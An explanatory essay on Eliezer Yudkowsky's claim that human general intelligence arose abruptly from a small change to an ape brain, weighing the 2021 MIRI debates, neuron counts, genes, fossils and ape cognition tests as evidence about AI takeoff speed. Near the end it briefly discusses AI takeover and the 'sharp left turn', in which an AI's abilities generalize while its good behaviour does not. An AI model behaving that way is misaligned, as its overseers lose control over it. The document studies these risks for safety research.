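# Yudkowsky's thesis that human general intelligence arose sharply

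## What Yudkowsky claims about the origin of human intelligence

Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same structure. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and the human brain has no extra organ for engineering or mathematics. The most obvious difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. This fairly modest difference in anatomy accompanies an enormous difference in effect on the world. Chimpanzees make simple tools and live in a shrinking belt of African forest, while humans have built cities, run nuclear reactors and walked on the Moon.

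Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues from this contrast that a modest change to an ape's brain produced a mind able to master almost any domain, and that AI could therefore become general abruptly too. He defended the idea at length in online chats that MIRI hosted between September and November 2021 and published between November 2021 and February 2022. His main opponent was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Other participants included Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas had shaped much of the thinking at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, and Richard Ngo of OpenAI. The participants typed quickly and revised their claims as they went, so it matters who wrote a sentence and on what day.

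On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky worked through Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage. The essay is about takeoff, the transition from AI with modest effects to AI far more capable than humans. Christiano argued that takeoff would be continuous, with somewhat weaker AI having large effects of its own years before very powerful AI exists. By his economic test, world output should double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Chimpanzees are a difficult case for this view because they look like a near-human precursor but have almost no near-human effects. Christiano replied that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, but Yudkowsky thought this reply overlooked what chimpanzees lack.

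### Generality and its supposed core

In his view, they lack generality, the ability to master many domains that a mind was neither evolved nor trained for. Building a nuclear plant requires nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and an understanding of heat. None of our ancestors faced these problems, so natural selection could not produce an instinct for each. It selected for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and the brains it produced later sufficed for building reactors. People also needed further inventions, such as writing and science, but these required no new brain design, so they could arrive in thousands of years instead of millions.

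Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, later used a more everyday analogy in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice moves to a new town and memorizes her routes to the hardware store and the office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps even design streets for another town. On this view, we should measure how much a mind can learn, which matters much more than what it already knows.

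Yudkowsky also claims that one central mechanism, which he calls a core of general intelligence, produces all this breadth. The argument for it starts from the fact that humans beat other primates at so many unrelated things at once. GreaterWrong's *General intelligence*, an entry in a community wiki, gives the example of an ancient Greek who sees nothing in common between sailing a ship and forging an anvil. Someone who knew that both depend on error-corrected movement and on plans made of smaller plans would be less surprised that one species excels at both. The inference is that different tasks must share hidden work, which humans must do better. But the entry allows that this advantage could come from several new algorithms, improvements to old ones and a bigger brain combined. That is equally compatible with a core and with many separate improvements that happen to help everywhere.

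### Two ways of putting the claim

On 14 September Yudkowsky put the claim in terms of distance in the space of possible designs. He argued that natural selection works by adding genes and can add only so many in the time it has, yet humans gained abilities in a great many domains together. He concluded that some small design enhancement to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it generalize far more widely. At some places in that space, he wrote, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability".

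Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) estimates that a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. (The usual approximation is 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, where *N* is the population and *s* the advantage, which gives 2 × 11.5 / 0.03.) At 25 years to a generation, that is roughly 19,000 years for one mutation. The seven million years or so of separate human ancestry would have room for about 365 such sweeps one after another, and many more in practice because sweeps overlap. This is far too few to produce a separate instinct for every skill needed to build a reactor, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that humans have some shared machinery for many domains. But it may still be plenty to rework a brain thoroughly, so the arithmetic gives much weaker support to the claim that the machinery was a small addition.

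On November 4, Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine brains as factories for a product he called G. He argued that a little G achieves nothing that a specialist cannot do better. An investor who wanted fast runners at almost any time in history would have put his money into cheetahs, with their well-tested muscles and tendons, because even a thousand years ago humans were still not the fastest creatures on Earth. Humans overtook cheetahs only once they had enough G to build machines. The next day Yudkowsky stated the general model, in which a central mechanism starts working when enough pieces come together, and then a great deal of it must accumulate before it does anything big.

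Yudkowsky did not present this as a change of mind, but the two versions differ. In the September version, the small enhancement leads to wide generalization. In the November version, the pieces may have taken tens of millions of years to assemble, and only the last one needs to be small. He had already clarified on 21 September that he did not place a giant algorithmic innovation after the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. The November version also includes a delay between when the core begins to work and when anyone would notice. For AI, he pictured a gear slotting into place, after which things move slowly for a while, with humans still pushing, and then build on themselves.

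That delay fits the long period in which hominids made little besides stone tools. It also makes the claim harder to refute, because an AI system that loses to specialized software at every commercially valuable task might have no core, or might have a working core that has not yet produced enough to compete.

A blunter version of the claim also circulates. It comes from Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who tried on 22 September to restate the disagreement for both sides. In his paraphrase, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an underlying driver of impact makes a "zero-to-one" transition, from wholly absent to human level or above, with nothing between, and that rats, dogs and chimpanzees are at zero. This is a useful caricature, but it is stronger than what Yudkowsky had written. A week earlier he had remarked that neither GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, nor MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing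 program, was as deeply general as a chimp, which makes little sense if a chimp has no generality at all. In 2013 he said that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, and the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies states that generality comes in degrees.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky never set the reasoning out formally in the chats. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

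1. The biological change that separated humans from other apes was small.
2. The gain in generality was large and of a new kind.
3. A small change with so large a result reveals something about possible minds, and not only about evolution.
4. AI development can meet the same feature.

So AI generality could arrive abruptly.

Yudkowsky's claim relies on the idea of a threshold, a point at which a small change in a system causes a large change in what it can do. His favourite illustration is a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it grows until something stops it, even though individual atoms behave the same way in both cases.

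Most of the dispute is over what human evolution shows about possible minds, and what that implies for AI. The existence of humans proves that at least one design as general as a human is possible, but not that every route to such a design runs through a threshold, or that AI researchers will take a route that does. Yudkowsky conceded part of this in September. He wrote that humans had become general without anything selecting for generality, so the curve should look at least somewhat different for engineers who are aiming at it. He also granted that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small corrections, had opened another way into some domains by absorbing shallow patterns from vast amounts of data. But he argued that the deeper kind of intelligence remains to be found, and that somebody may find it before the shallow kind has transformed the economy.

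The word "could" therefore commits Yudkowsky only to rejecting the inference that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have had at least a tenth of the impact. Chimpanzees, he says, had 95% of the technology but less than a tenth of the impact. The word does not commit him to a date or to AI following the human timetable. When he and Christiano worked through the analogy on 4 November, it implied an AI that becomes able to build better robots about an hour before it becomes able to take over the world. Yudkowsky said this was what had happened historically, not his median estimate.

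The argument also does not establish foom, a very fast takeoff driven by AI improving AI. GreaterWrong treats belief in general intelligence and belief in rapid capability gain as separable, but notes that people who hold one tend to hold the other. Yudkowsky holds both. What he expected in 2021 was much bolder than "could", but he relied on further considerations to support it, such as an AI's access to its own code and the ease of running it on more hardware.

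### The mechanism Yudkowsky would not describe

An account of how the core works would greatly strengthen the argument, but Yudkowsky declined to give one. In an exchange with Ngo that MIRI published in February 2022, he said that he had specific ideas about how to reach general AI by means other than adding more layers to existing networks. He explained that he didn't share them because a true theory of this kind would harm the world by helping people build general AI, while a false one would make any argument that rests on it unsound.

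Yudkowsky did give some hints. In September, purely for concreteness, he had described a chimpanzee's perception, concepts and memory with "some reflection" added. When Ngo asked what kind of thinking it would take to invent nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's list included discarding old generalizations and finding new ways to represent a question. He added that he hoped the list would be useless to AI developers.

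Instead of giving the mechanism, Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who learned any real detail about general intelligence would predictably move toward his view, so they might as well move now. Ngo's own experience was a counterexample. He had found the comparison with human evolution fairly compelling until he looked into the details, and then became less convinced, because a sharp cultural shift seemed to explain part of the human jump and would not recur in training an AI. Soares, who was moderating, told Yudkowsky that Ngo seemed to be asking him to either clarify the claim or back down from it. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to make the argument for the case Ngo cared about. He fell back on a more general expectation that complicated histories tend to contain thresholds, and that the history of AI will look simple only to people who do not yet know it.

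That is a reasonable guess, but it only supports thresholds of some kind somewhere, which is a much weaker claim than a threshold in generality. Because Yudkowsky doesn't describe the mechanism, nobody can check whether a given AI system lacks the core, or tell a core apart from an accumulation of ordinary improvements. The omission also weakens one of his complaints about "Takeoff speeds", that Christiano treated intelligence as a black box and assumed smoothness because he couldn't see how it worked, since Yudkowsky's readers can't see how it works either.

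### The idea before and after 2021

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI before an audience of blog readers, as Scott Alexander recounts in the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with one invention leading to the next over decades. Yudkowsky expected the move from human-like AI to superintelligence to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson compared AI with economic speedups such as agriculture, while Yudkowsky compared it with the appearance of human intelligence and of self-replicating life.

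In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to put the precedent in more economic terms by asking what return a mind gets from investing in its own improvement. He argued that evolution had not run into steeply diminishing returns, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (In a footnote, he called a brief version of this point "incredibly oversimplified".) He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the human body's supply. If better neural algorithms had merely allowed the same thinking with less energy, selection should have shrunk the brain and used the energy elsewhere. Instead the brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the better algorithms must have made additional brain more worth having. He thought most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees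 was "almost certainly algorithmic".

Yudkowsky also considered the objection that the human leap was a one-time gain. On this view, humans may be impressive mainly because there are many of them and they can talk, and language is a threshold that a lineage crosses only once. He was willing to believe that hominids had crossed such thresholds, but he doubted that so young a species was already 99% of the way over them, and he found it very hard to believe that there were no more ahead.

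In 2013, Yudkowsky used the hominid record to put a lower bound on the returns to better minds, as part of a case for an intelligence explosion. By 2021, in his debate with Christiano, he used it mainly as a counterexample to continuity. This requires less evidence, since one clear case can refute a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. But Christiano claimed only a strong tendency, so a single case leaves most of his view intact.

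The most recent statement comes from the supplement to the 2025 book, whose first chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power" (*Resources for Chapter 1*). In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably." They still read the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence of at least one threshold, but they describe the biology differently. They write that the main difference in gross anatomy is size, and that humans run a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. In their account, brains in our lineage changed gradually, getting a little bigger and a little better at each step. They say they do not know what made the difference, but it may have been communication, a grasp of abstract concepts, or a mixture of factors that each had to be good enough.

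This is more modest than Yudkowsky's position in 2021, when he had specific ideas and was keeping them to himself, although someone can have a theory of how to build a general mind without knowing which change mattered in hominids. They are also modest about AI, writing that another three- or fourfold increase in size might be enough, or that it might take a new architecture and a decade of science. Language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. The threshold might instead be a fix for poor long-term memory, or the point at which AI can build better AI.

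In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also give the thesis a smaller role. They say their case for catastrophe does not depend on a fast takeoff, only on AI continuing to improve until it surpasses people at predicting and steering the world. Thresholds affect how much warning there would be, and therefore how early people would have to act.

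## Whether humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size or in kind

Yudkowsky's first two premises are that a small biological change separated humans from other apes, and that it brought a large gain in generality, of a new kind. On 21 September 2021 Ajeya Cotra asked him what would follow if the change had mostly been in brain size. He answered that this would be "a pretty different world", and that his views on AI takeoff would change too. If hominids had become predictably more intelligent by adding more of the same brain, intelligence would be less strange and less dangerous than he thought.

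Christiano guessed that the main difference between chimpanzees and humans is brain size, or the number of neurons, particularly in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer). Brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds long before humans existed, so whatever started the growth must be much older than our split from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are also among the cleverest non-human animals, so if humans owed their abilities to something chimpanzees lack altogether, it would be quite a coincidence that it appeared in such a close relative of theirs.

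Yudkowsky replied that if more neurons reliably produced more intelligence, large animals should have evolved high intelligence before humans did, and early dinosaurs had plenty of time to do so. A given amount of extra brain uses a smaller share of a large animal's energy. An elephant's head is also already big enough for a human-sized brain, so elephants would avoid the deaths in childbirth that large brains cause in humans. He concluded that these animals lacked the neural algorithms that make extra brain worth having.

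Cotra asked whether anyone had calculated how quickly brains should have grown if size were the main factor. Yudkowsky had no such calculation, and the argument badly needs one, because it only works if intelligence would have greatly benefited dinosaurs. Cotra found it plausible that selection for general intelligence had been weak to moderate. Christiano thought that elephants would have become much smarter within tens of millions of years, or perhaps a hundred million, if a faster lineage hadn't done so first. He also pointed to birds, which do more with less energy than primates do. Clever brains that use little energy are evidently possible, but most lineages never evolved them, so we can't infer that evolution will make an improvement just because an animal has enough energy to support it.

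### What Yudkowsky's clarification gave up

The elephant argument compares hominids with elephants and dinosaurs, not with chimpanzees. When Christiano pressed him on this, Yudkowsky said that natural selection is a fairly smooth process, so about 95% of what hominids had and dinosaurs lacked should already have been in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Cotra observed that he had argued for algorithmic innovation between dinosaurs and humans, but not yet for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that the later innovation was "not mandated by the model the same way". He still expected, though less firmly, that many genes affecting brain circuitry had changed while hominid brains were growing.

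Yudkowsky had gone further in *New report*, the 2013 post announcing that year's paper. He wrote that better software probably explained most of the difference even between *Homo sapiens* and *Australopithecus*, which lived well after the split from chimpanzees.

The clarification weakens the popular "zero-to-one" version of the thesis most. If 95% of the machinery was in the last common ancestor, chimpanzees probably have most of it too. Humans would then differ from them in the remaining 5%, in having more brain, or in both. Yudkowsky can still say that the last 5% took our ancestors over a threshold, but he needs separate evidence for that, because the comparison with dinosaurs mostly concerns the 95%.

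By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a disagreement. Christiano said he could accept recent changes as large as the step from LSTMs, an older neural network design, to the transformers behind modern language models, as long as about ten such changes had come earlier. Yudkowsky asked about 27 recent changes and 243 earlier ones. Christiano said "sure", but added that 27 changes of that size were not plausible. He had already allowed that what he called "size" might include algorithmic improvements that tend to come with size and resemble earlier ones in primates. Yudkowsky wrote that he was again confused about the cruxes of their disagreement.

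The next day Cotra asked why, if the big innovation came somewhere between dinosaurs and early primates or birds, the matching innovation in AI couldn't already have happened. Her candidates were the invention of neural networks, which she put in the 1960s, and of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's connections, in the 1980s. Yudkowsky's next messages addressed her older questions about wages and model sizes. I think his thesis needs an answer to this one, because an old innovation followed by a long period of scaling is much closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

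### Neurons in elephants and whales

Carl Shulman had once shared Yudkowsky's worry about large animals and had looked for biological answers. One is that a brain's weight is a poor guide to its number of neurons. Using counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, he reported that brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents, but only 1.1 in primates. Ten times the neurons therefore means about 40 times the brain mass in a rodent and about 13 times in a primate. Primates could add neurons with less extra brain mass, and this "hardware" advantage is much older than humans.

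In newer figures, the difference between primates and other mammals is smaller for whole brains. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give exponents of 1.29 for non-primate mammals and 1.13 for primates, so a brain with ten times the neurons has about 20 times the mass in non-primates and 13 times in primates. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* gives an exponent of 1.5 for rodents and their close relatives, slightly below Shulman's number. The difference is still large in the cortex, where the exponents are 1.58 for non-primates and 1.09 for primates, or about 38 and 12 times the mass.

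Shulman's claim about elephants also holds up. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) broke down the brain of one adult male African elephant into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted samples of it. They found three times as many neurons as in a human brain, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Shulman thought the cerebellum was so large in elephants because it controls the trunk. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used the same method on half the brain of one minke whale and doubled the result.

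| | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

On these counts, elephants and whales have far fewer cortical neurons than humans, so they are not counterexamples to the size theory. But the figures for each large animal come from a single specimen, and Herculano-Houzel, who worked on both studies, is a leading advocate of the idea that the number of cortical neurons determines cognitive ability. Earlier researchers estimated from thin slices of tissue that the minke whale has about 13 billion cortical neurons and the pilot whale over 37 billion, more than twice the human figure. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues attribute those estimates to too little sampling.

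Estimates of human neuron counts also vary widely. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the whole-brain total could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the cortex with averages from 10 to 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by 100% or more. Gorillas and orangutans have about half the human average of 16 billion cortical neurons, so some people may not have many more than a gorilla. This is a problem for explaining human abilities by neuron count.

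Shulman's other explanation was that some animals benefit less from intelligence. Among people, he said, test scores correlate with job success at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, but at more like 0.2 for simple manual work. For an animal that grazes or has no hands, the figure might be 0.1 or 0.05, which would mean 4 to 10 times less fitness from the same gain in intelligence. These animal figures are guesses. An elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a human, so if energy use rises with the three-quarter power of body mass, its energy budget is about 16 times larger. The same amount of extra brain would then use a 16 times smaller share of that budget, while being only 4 to 10 times less useful. The lower benefit doesn't fully offset the lower energy burden, so the wasteful packing of neurons in elephant brains has to account for the rest.

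Dinosaurs are harder to judge because both their metabolism and their brains are disputed. Shulman noted that a cold-blooded dinosaur would have had a tenth of the energy budget of a mammal its size. Herculano-Houzel has estimated neuron numbers for *Tyrannosaurus rex* comparable to those of monkeys and apes. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* defends an earlier critique that rejected both that comparison and the use of neuron counts to infer how extinct animals thought.

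Shulman said his explanations "still are not fully satisfying". Brain volume has a genetic correlation of only 0.24 with cognitive function, so most of the genetic influence on ability must work through something else. He wanted much finer data on what that was. He leaned towards the scaling view but did not think anyone had conclusively shown it.

### Christiano's four standard deviations

Christiano had a separate reason for taking brain size seriously. He said that extrapolating from the effect of brain size among humans would put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. He had expected real chimpanzees to fall far short of this prediction, and was surprised that they roughly matched it.

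He did not show his working, but it can be reconstructed. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive test scores at 0.3 to 0.4. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 cubic centimetres for an ape-sized brain and at least 1,350 for a modern human brain. If the standard deviation of human brain volume is 10% of the mean, it is 135 cubic centimetres.

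- **Linear extrapolation:** the ape brain is 900 cubic centimetres smaller, which is 6.7 standard deviations of volume. Multiplying by 0.3 to 0.4 gives a deficit of 2.0 to 2.7 standard deviations in ability, or an IQ of about 60 to 70.
- **Logarithmic extrapolation:** the human brain is three times larger, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.1, which is 11 standard deviations when each is about 0.1. The deficit is then 3.3 to 4.4, or an IQ of about 34 to 51.

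Christiano's figure fits the logarithmic version, in which each doubling of the brain brings the same gain. The linear version predicts that chimpanzees would be like people with a mild intellectual disability, most of whom can talk, so on that version size leaves much of the difference between chimpanzees and humans unexplained. The human data do not settle which version to use, because both extrapolate far beyond the range of healthy human brains. The correlation may also overstate the effect of volume itself.

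Yudkowsky objected that most people with an IQ of 40 are not scaled-down humans. Many have suffered damage to their brains or their development, and enough damage can leave a person less capable than any ape. So even if a chimpanzee matched such a person on some test, that would not show that a smaller healthy human brain works like a chimpanzee's. He added that what humans do "is not just scaled-up chimpstuff!"

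The extinct species *Homo floresiensis* provides a rough check on the extrapolation, which would rank it with chimpanzees. According to the same review, it lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago and made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. It was only about a metre tall, and a small body may need less brain to run it, but the tools suggest that something besides brain volume had changed in the human line.

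### Human-specific genes

In 2021 Yudkowsky said he would like to see datable mutations in brain-related genes, as evidence of selection on something other than brain size. Geneticists now have a much better view of these genes. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports the genomes of six ape species almost without gaps. It dates the split between humans and chimpanzees to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, which leaves time for about 290 to 330 of the successive genetic sweeps described earlier, instead of 365.

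They also found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome does not line up one-to-one with another's. This is much more than the roughly 1% difference people often quote between humans and chimpanzees, but it is weak evidence against a small biological change. Much of the difference lies in repetitive stretches of DNA that are hard to align, and few of these have any known connection with the brain.

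The genes linked to cortical growth mostly support Christiano's view. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* lists at least five families of duplicated genes that researchers have implicated in the growth of the human frontal cortex. Four of them, including *NOTCH2NL* and *ARHGAP11B*, increase or maintain the supply of the progenitor cells that produce neurons, so they build more of the same. The fifth, *SRGAP2C*, changes how neurons connect by slowing the maturing of synapses and making them denser. However, researchers trying to explain a bigger cortex will naturally find genes that enlarge it, and changes in wiring are harder to spot.

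The dates don't suggest that a single genetic change set off the rapid growth of hominin brains. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* places the origin of *ARHGAP11B* about 5 million years ago, well over two million years before that growth began. Either the gene did little at first or it needed other changes alongside it. Both possibilities would fit Yudkowsky's later picture of many pieces slowly coming together, but they would fit an ordinary accumulation of improvements equally well. *Duplicate, diversify, repeat* (Egyes and Gokhman, 2026) still describes the genetic changes behind the expansion of the cortex as poorly understood.

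### Whether brains grew gradually

Fossils also give evidence of how small and sudden the biological change was. Australopithecines had brains about as large as expected for apes of their body size. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* describes a steep upturn when *Homo* appeared around 2.5 million years ago, while a model cited in *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* dates the change of pace to 2.1 million years ago. So our ancestors' brains stayed close to the ape pattern for more than half the time since the split from chimpanzees.

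Average hominin brain size could have risen because brains grew gradually within species, or because big-brained species outlasted small-brained ones whose brains never changed. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tried to separate the two explanations using 285 fossil skulls. They repeated each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and relationships. They found that brains grew over time within species, and faster in the more recent ones. Once they had accounted for body mass, they found no additional trend between species. This is evidence against brain size staying constant for long periods and then suddenly jumping.

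Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, reached a different result with 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls. They compared six models of evolution, including steady selection in one direction and punctuated jumps. For the main change in braincase shape in our lineage, random drift received 96% of the statistical support and steady selection under 4%. For braincase size, stasis was the best-supported model.

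Stasis is a strange description of a braincase that grew a great deal and then shrank slightly, and the result probably reflects how little data the models had. They represented each lineage as five or six groups of skulls in order of age. In the Neanderthal lineage, leaving out early *Homo* or merging the Neanderthal groups shifted support towards punctuated jumps or selection towards an optimum. Püschel and colleagues' study is better suited to assessing pace, because it uses individual dates and adjusts for body size.

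Neither study finds good evidence of one abrupt anatomical change, and the fossils count against a small, sudden biological change. They don't settle whether the gain in generality was sharp, because ability could cross a threshold while the brain grew gradually, just as a nuclear pile can go critical while somebody adds uranium at a constant rate.

### Apes and children on the same tests

Psychologists have compared living apes with children to find out whether humans gained a new kind of intelligence. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone or following a pointing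 hand, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that.

A central mechanism that improves everything should have given the children an advantage on the physical tasks too. The result fits better with a specialized talent for learning from others, which would make culture a large part of the human rise. But toddlers are still developing, and Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, found that children and apes were level on physical tasks at age two and that children were ahead by age four. Yudkowsky could read this as general ability arriving late, but two more years of language and teaching could equally explain it.

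Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2019) object in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* that such tests compare children from ordinary homes with apes raised in institutions, so upbringing and species vary together. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to baboons and macaques in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*. The monkeys did about as well as the apes on most of them, despite having much smaller brains. Since the tasks barely distinguish monkeys from apes, they may also miss what distinguishes humans from chimpanzees.

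The best-known scientific case for a difference in kind is *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), by Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli. They accept that animals notice relations between things they can perceive, for instance that two shapes are the same. But they think only humans reason about relations between relations, and can see that two situations share a structure when nothing in them looks alike. They argue that this one difference shows up across tool use, causal reasoning, social understanding and language. This is the closest proposal in the field to Yudkowsky's core of general intelligence. If it is right, it strongly supports his claim that human generality is new, though it doesn't show that the biological change behind the difference was small.

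Critics have questioned both the uniqueness of the ability and its source. In a commentary published with the article, Gentner and Christie argued that language itself builds much of this skill, and that chimpanzees trained with symbols do better on relational problems. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues trained two hooded crows to match identical items. Without further training, the birds then matched pairs by relation, so that when shown a pair of equal items they chose another such pair. Penn and his co-authors had already objected to tests of this type, because an animal can pass by noticing how varied a display looks, without comparing relations.

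## Whether AI should be expected to repeat the human pattern

Even if human generality did arrive sharply after a small biological change, Yudkowsky still has to show that this reflects something about minds in general, and that AI developers will encounter the same kind of jump. His opponents pointed to several differences between evolution and engineering that could explain a jump in humans without implying one in AI.

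### Usefulness

Christiano's main answer to the chimpanzee example is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Evolution gradually improves whatever helps an animal reproduce, while traits outside that target can change very quickly. Ability at science and industry was outside the target, so it could jump. AI developers will work on usefulness directly, so it should rise steadily. He made a similar argument about universality, his term for the ability to keep learning without a fixed ceiling. If universality is so valuable, designers will build it in as early as they can, even if it makes their systems slower or more expensive, so the first universal AI would be quite weak.

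In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript that begins on 14 September, Yudkowsky replied that evolution's aims don't affect which designs are possible. If a few added genes were enough to make a chimpanzee-like mind general, he argued, AI researchers could take a similarly short step. He thought Christiano was arguing from ignorance, since different circumstances might make AI develop differently but don't show that it will develop smoothly. He wanted Christiano to say which curve relates effort to ability and how it changes when engineers replace evolution, as Yudkowsky had tried to do in 2013.

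Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first universal AI would be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But it might quickly become much stronger if its developers gave it a hundred times more computing power. It might also start with abilities that no primate had at the same stage, such as writing code, doing exact arithmetic or becoming superhuman at Go after a day of playing against itself.

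Yudkowsky's reply shows at most that a short step to generality exists, and researchers could build many useful systems before they find it. Christiano's objection shows that a chimpanzee's uselessness is a poor guide to what an AI with comparable machinery could do for its owners. But optimizing for usefulness produces steady progress only if intermediate designs exist. The Wright brothers, for example, were optimizing for flight, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their earlier prototypes were not planes that flew 80% slower.

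Christiano also put his objection in terms of probability. Suppose intelligence is an ordinary, smooth technology and evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, and let *p* be the chance of a jump like the human one under those assumptions. Seeing the jump can then multiply the odds that intelligence is inherently prone to jumps by at most 1/*p*. Someone who starts at 20% could rise to at most 33% if *p* is 1/2, or 71% if *p* is 1/10. Yudkowsky answered that theories which explain away the few contrary data points often start with a low probability. Neither gave a value for *p*, although much of their disagreement depends on it.

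The history of technology gives some idea of how smooth engineered progress usually is. Christiano said that in fields with a lot of money and impact, most progress is gradual by most measures. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* looked at about 50 technologies and found big discontinuities much more often than the 5% that participants kept mentioning. These included the Bessemer process for making steel and the de Laval nozzle, which speeds up a jet of gas. But one person picked the sample and decided what counted as big. In the same conversation, Rob Bensinger argued that the properties of general AI are a question of computer science. If so, base rates from past technologies are only a starting point.

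Progress can also be steady on one measure and sudden in its effects. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical score that rises from 66 to 200 in one year and transforms society, after which people find a metric on which progress had been steady all along. Christiano's argument therefore requires a curve that is smooth and also rises slowly enough for AI to spend years being useful but not yet overwhelming.

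### Culture

In Ngo and Yudkowsky (autumn 2021), Ngo attributed part of the human jump to culture, which he said was a sharp threshold for humans because they had nobody to learn it from. If another intelligent species had already existed, our ancestors could have borrowed its culture and developed more gradually. AI can learn from humans in this way. It trains on what people have written, and people can do whatever it still can't.

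Yudkowsky partly agreed, and this was one reason he expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it could bypass human industry. Companies would combine human workers with one thing that AI did well, and their owners would keep the profits without trying anything more ambitious. On this view, human help makes the early impact of AI more gradual but also hides how close AI is to working without that help.

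Whether human help keeps AI's impact gradual depends on how quickly AI takes over the last parts of a job. If AI does 90% of a job almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes ten times faster. At 99% it goes a hundred times faster, and at 100% people no longer limit the speed at all. The world gets plenty of warning if AI spends years between 90% and 99%, but if it goes from 90% to 100% in one step, the people who fill the gaps in Ngo's account become unnecessary all at once.

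Yudkowsky also replied that AI has advantages that hominids lacked. Human brains can't merge or grow on demand, whereas developers might run more and more of an AI. He compared this to communication between humans, "but squared". Ngo objected that it was hard to make a trained network use more computing power. His objection was reasonable in 2021, but developers now routinely let models compute for longer on harder questions. Yudkowsky was right to suggest that designs which struggle to use more computing power would give way to better ones. However, the ease of enlarging an AI mostly affects how fast AI improves, and doesn't show that its abilities contain a threshold.

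Pope (2023) developed the cultural objection further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalize far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. People who expect one often argue that evolution, a slow optimizer, produced human minds, which then improved much faster than evolution could improve them. They argue that gradient descent might similarly produce something inside an AI that improves faster than training improves it.

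Pope argues that the human jump had a cause that doesn't apply to AI training. Animals learn throughout their lives, but when a generation dies, what it learned is lost and only a slight change in the balance of genes remains. Humans began passing their learning on, which was an enormous gain because so much had been lost before. AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate, because gradient descent stores what a network learns directly in its connections, which developers can copy.

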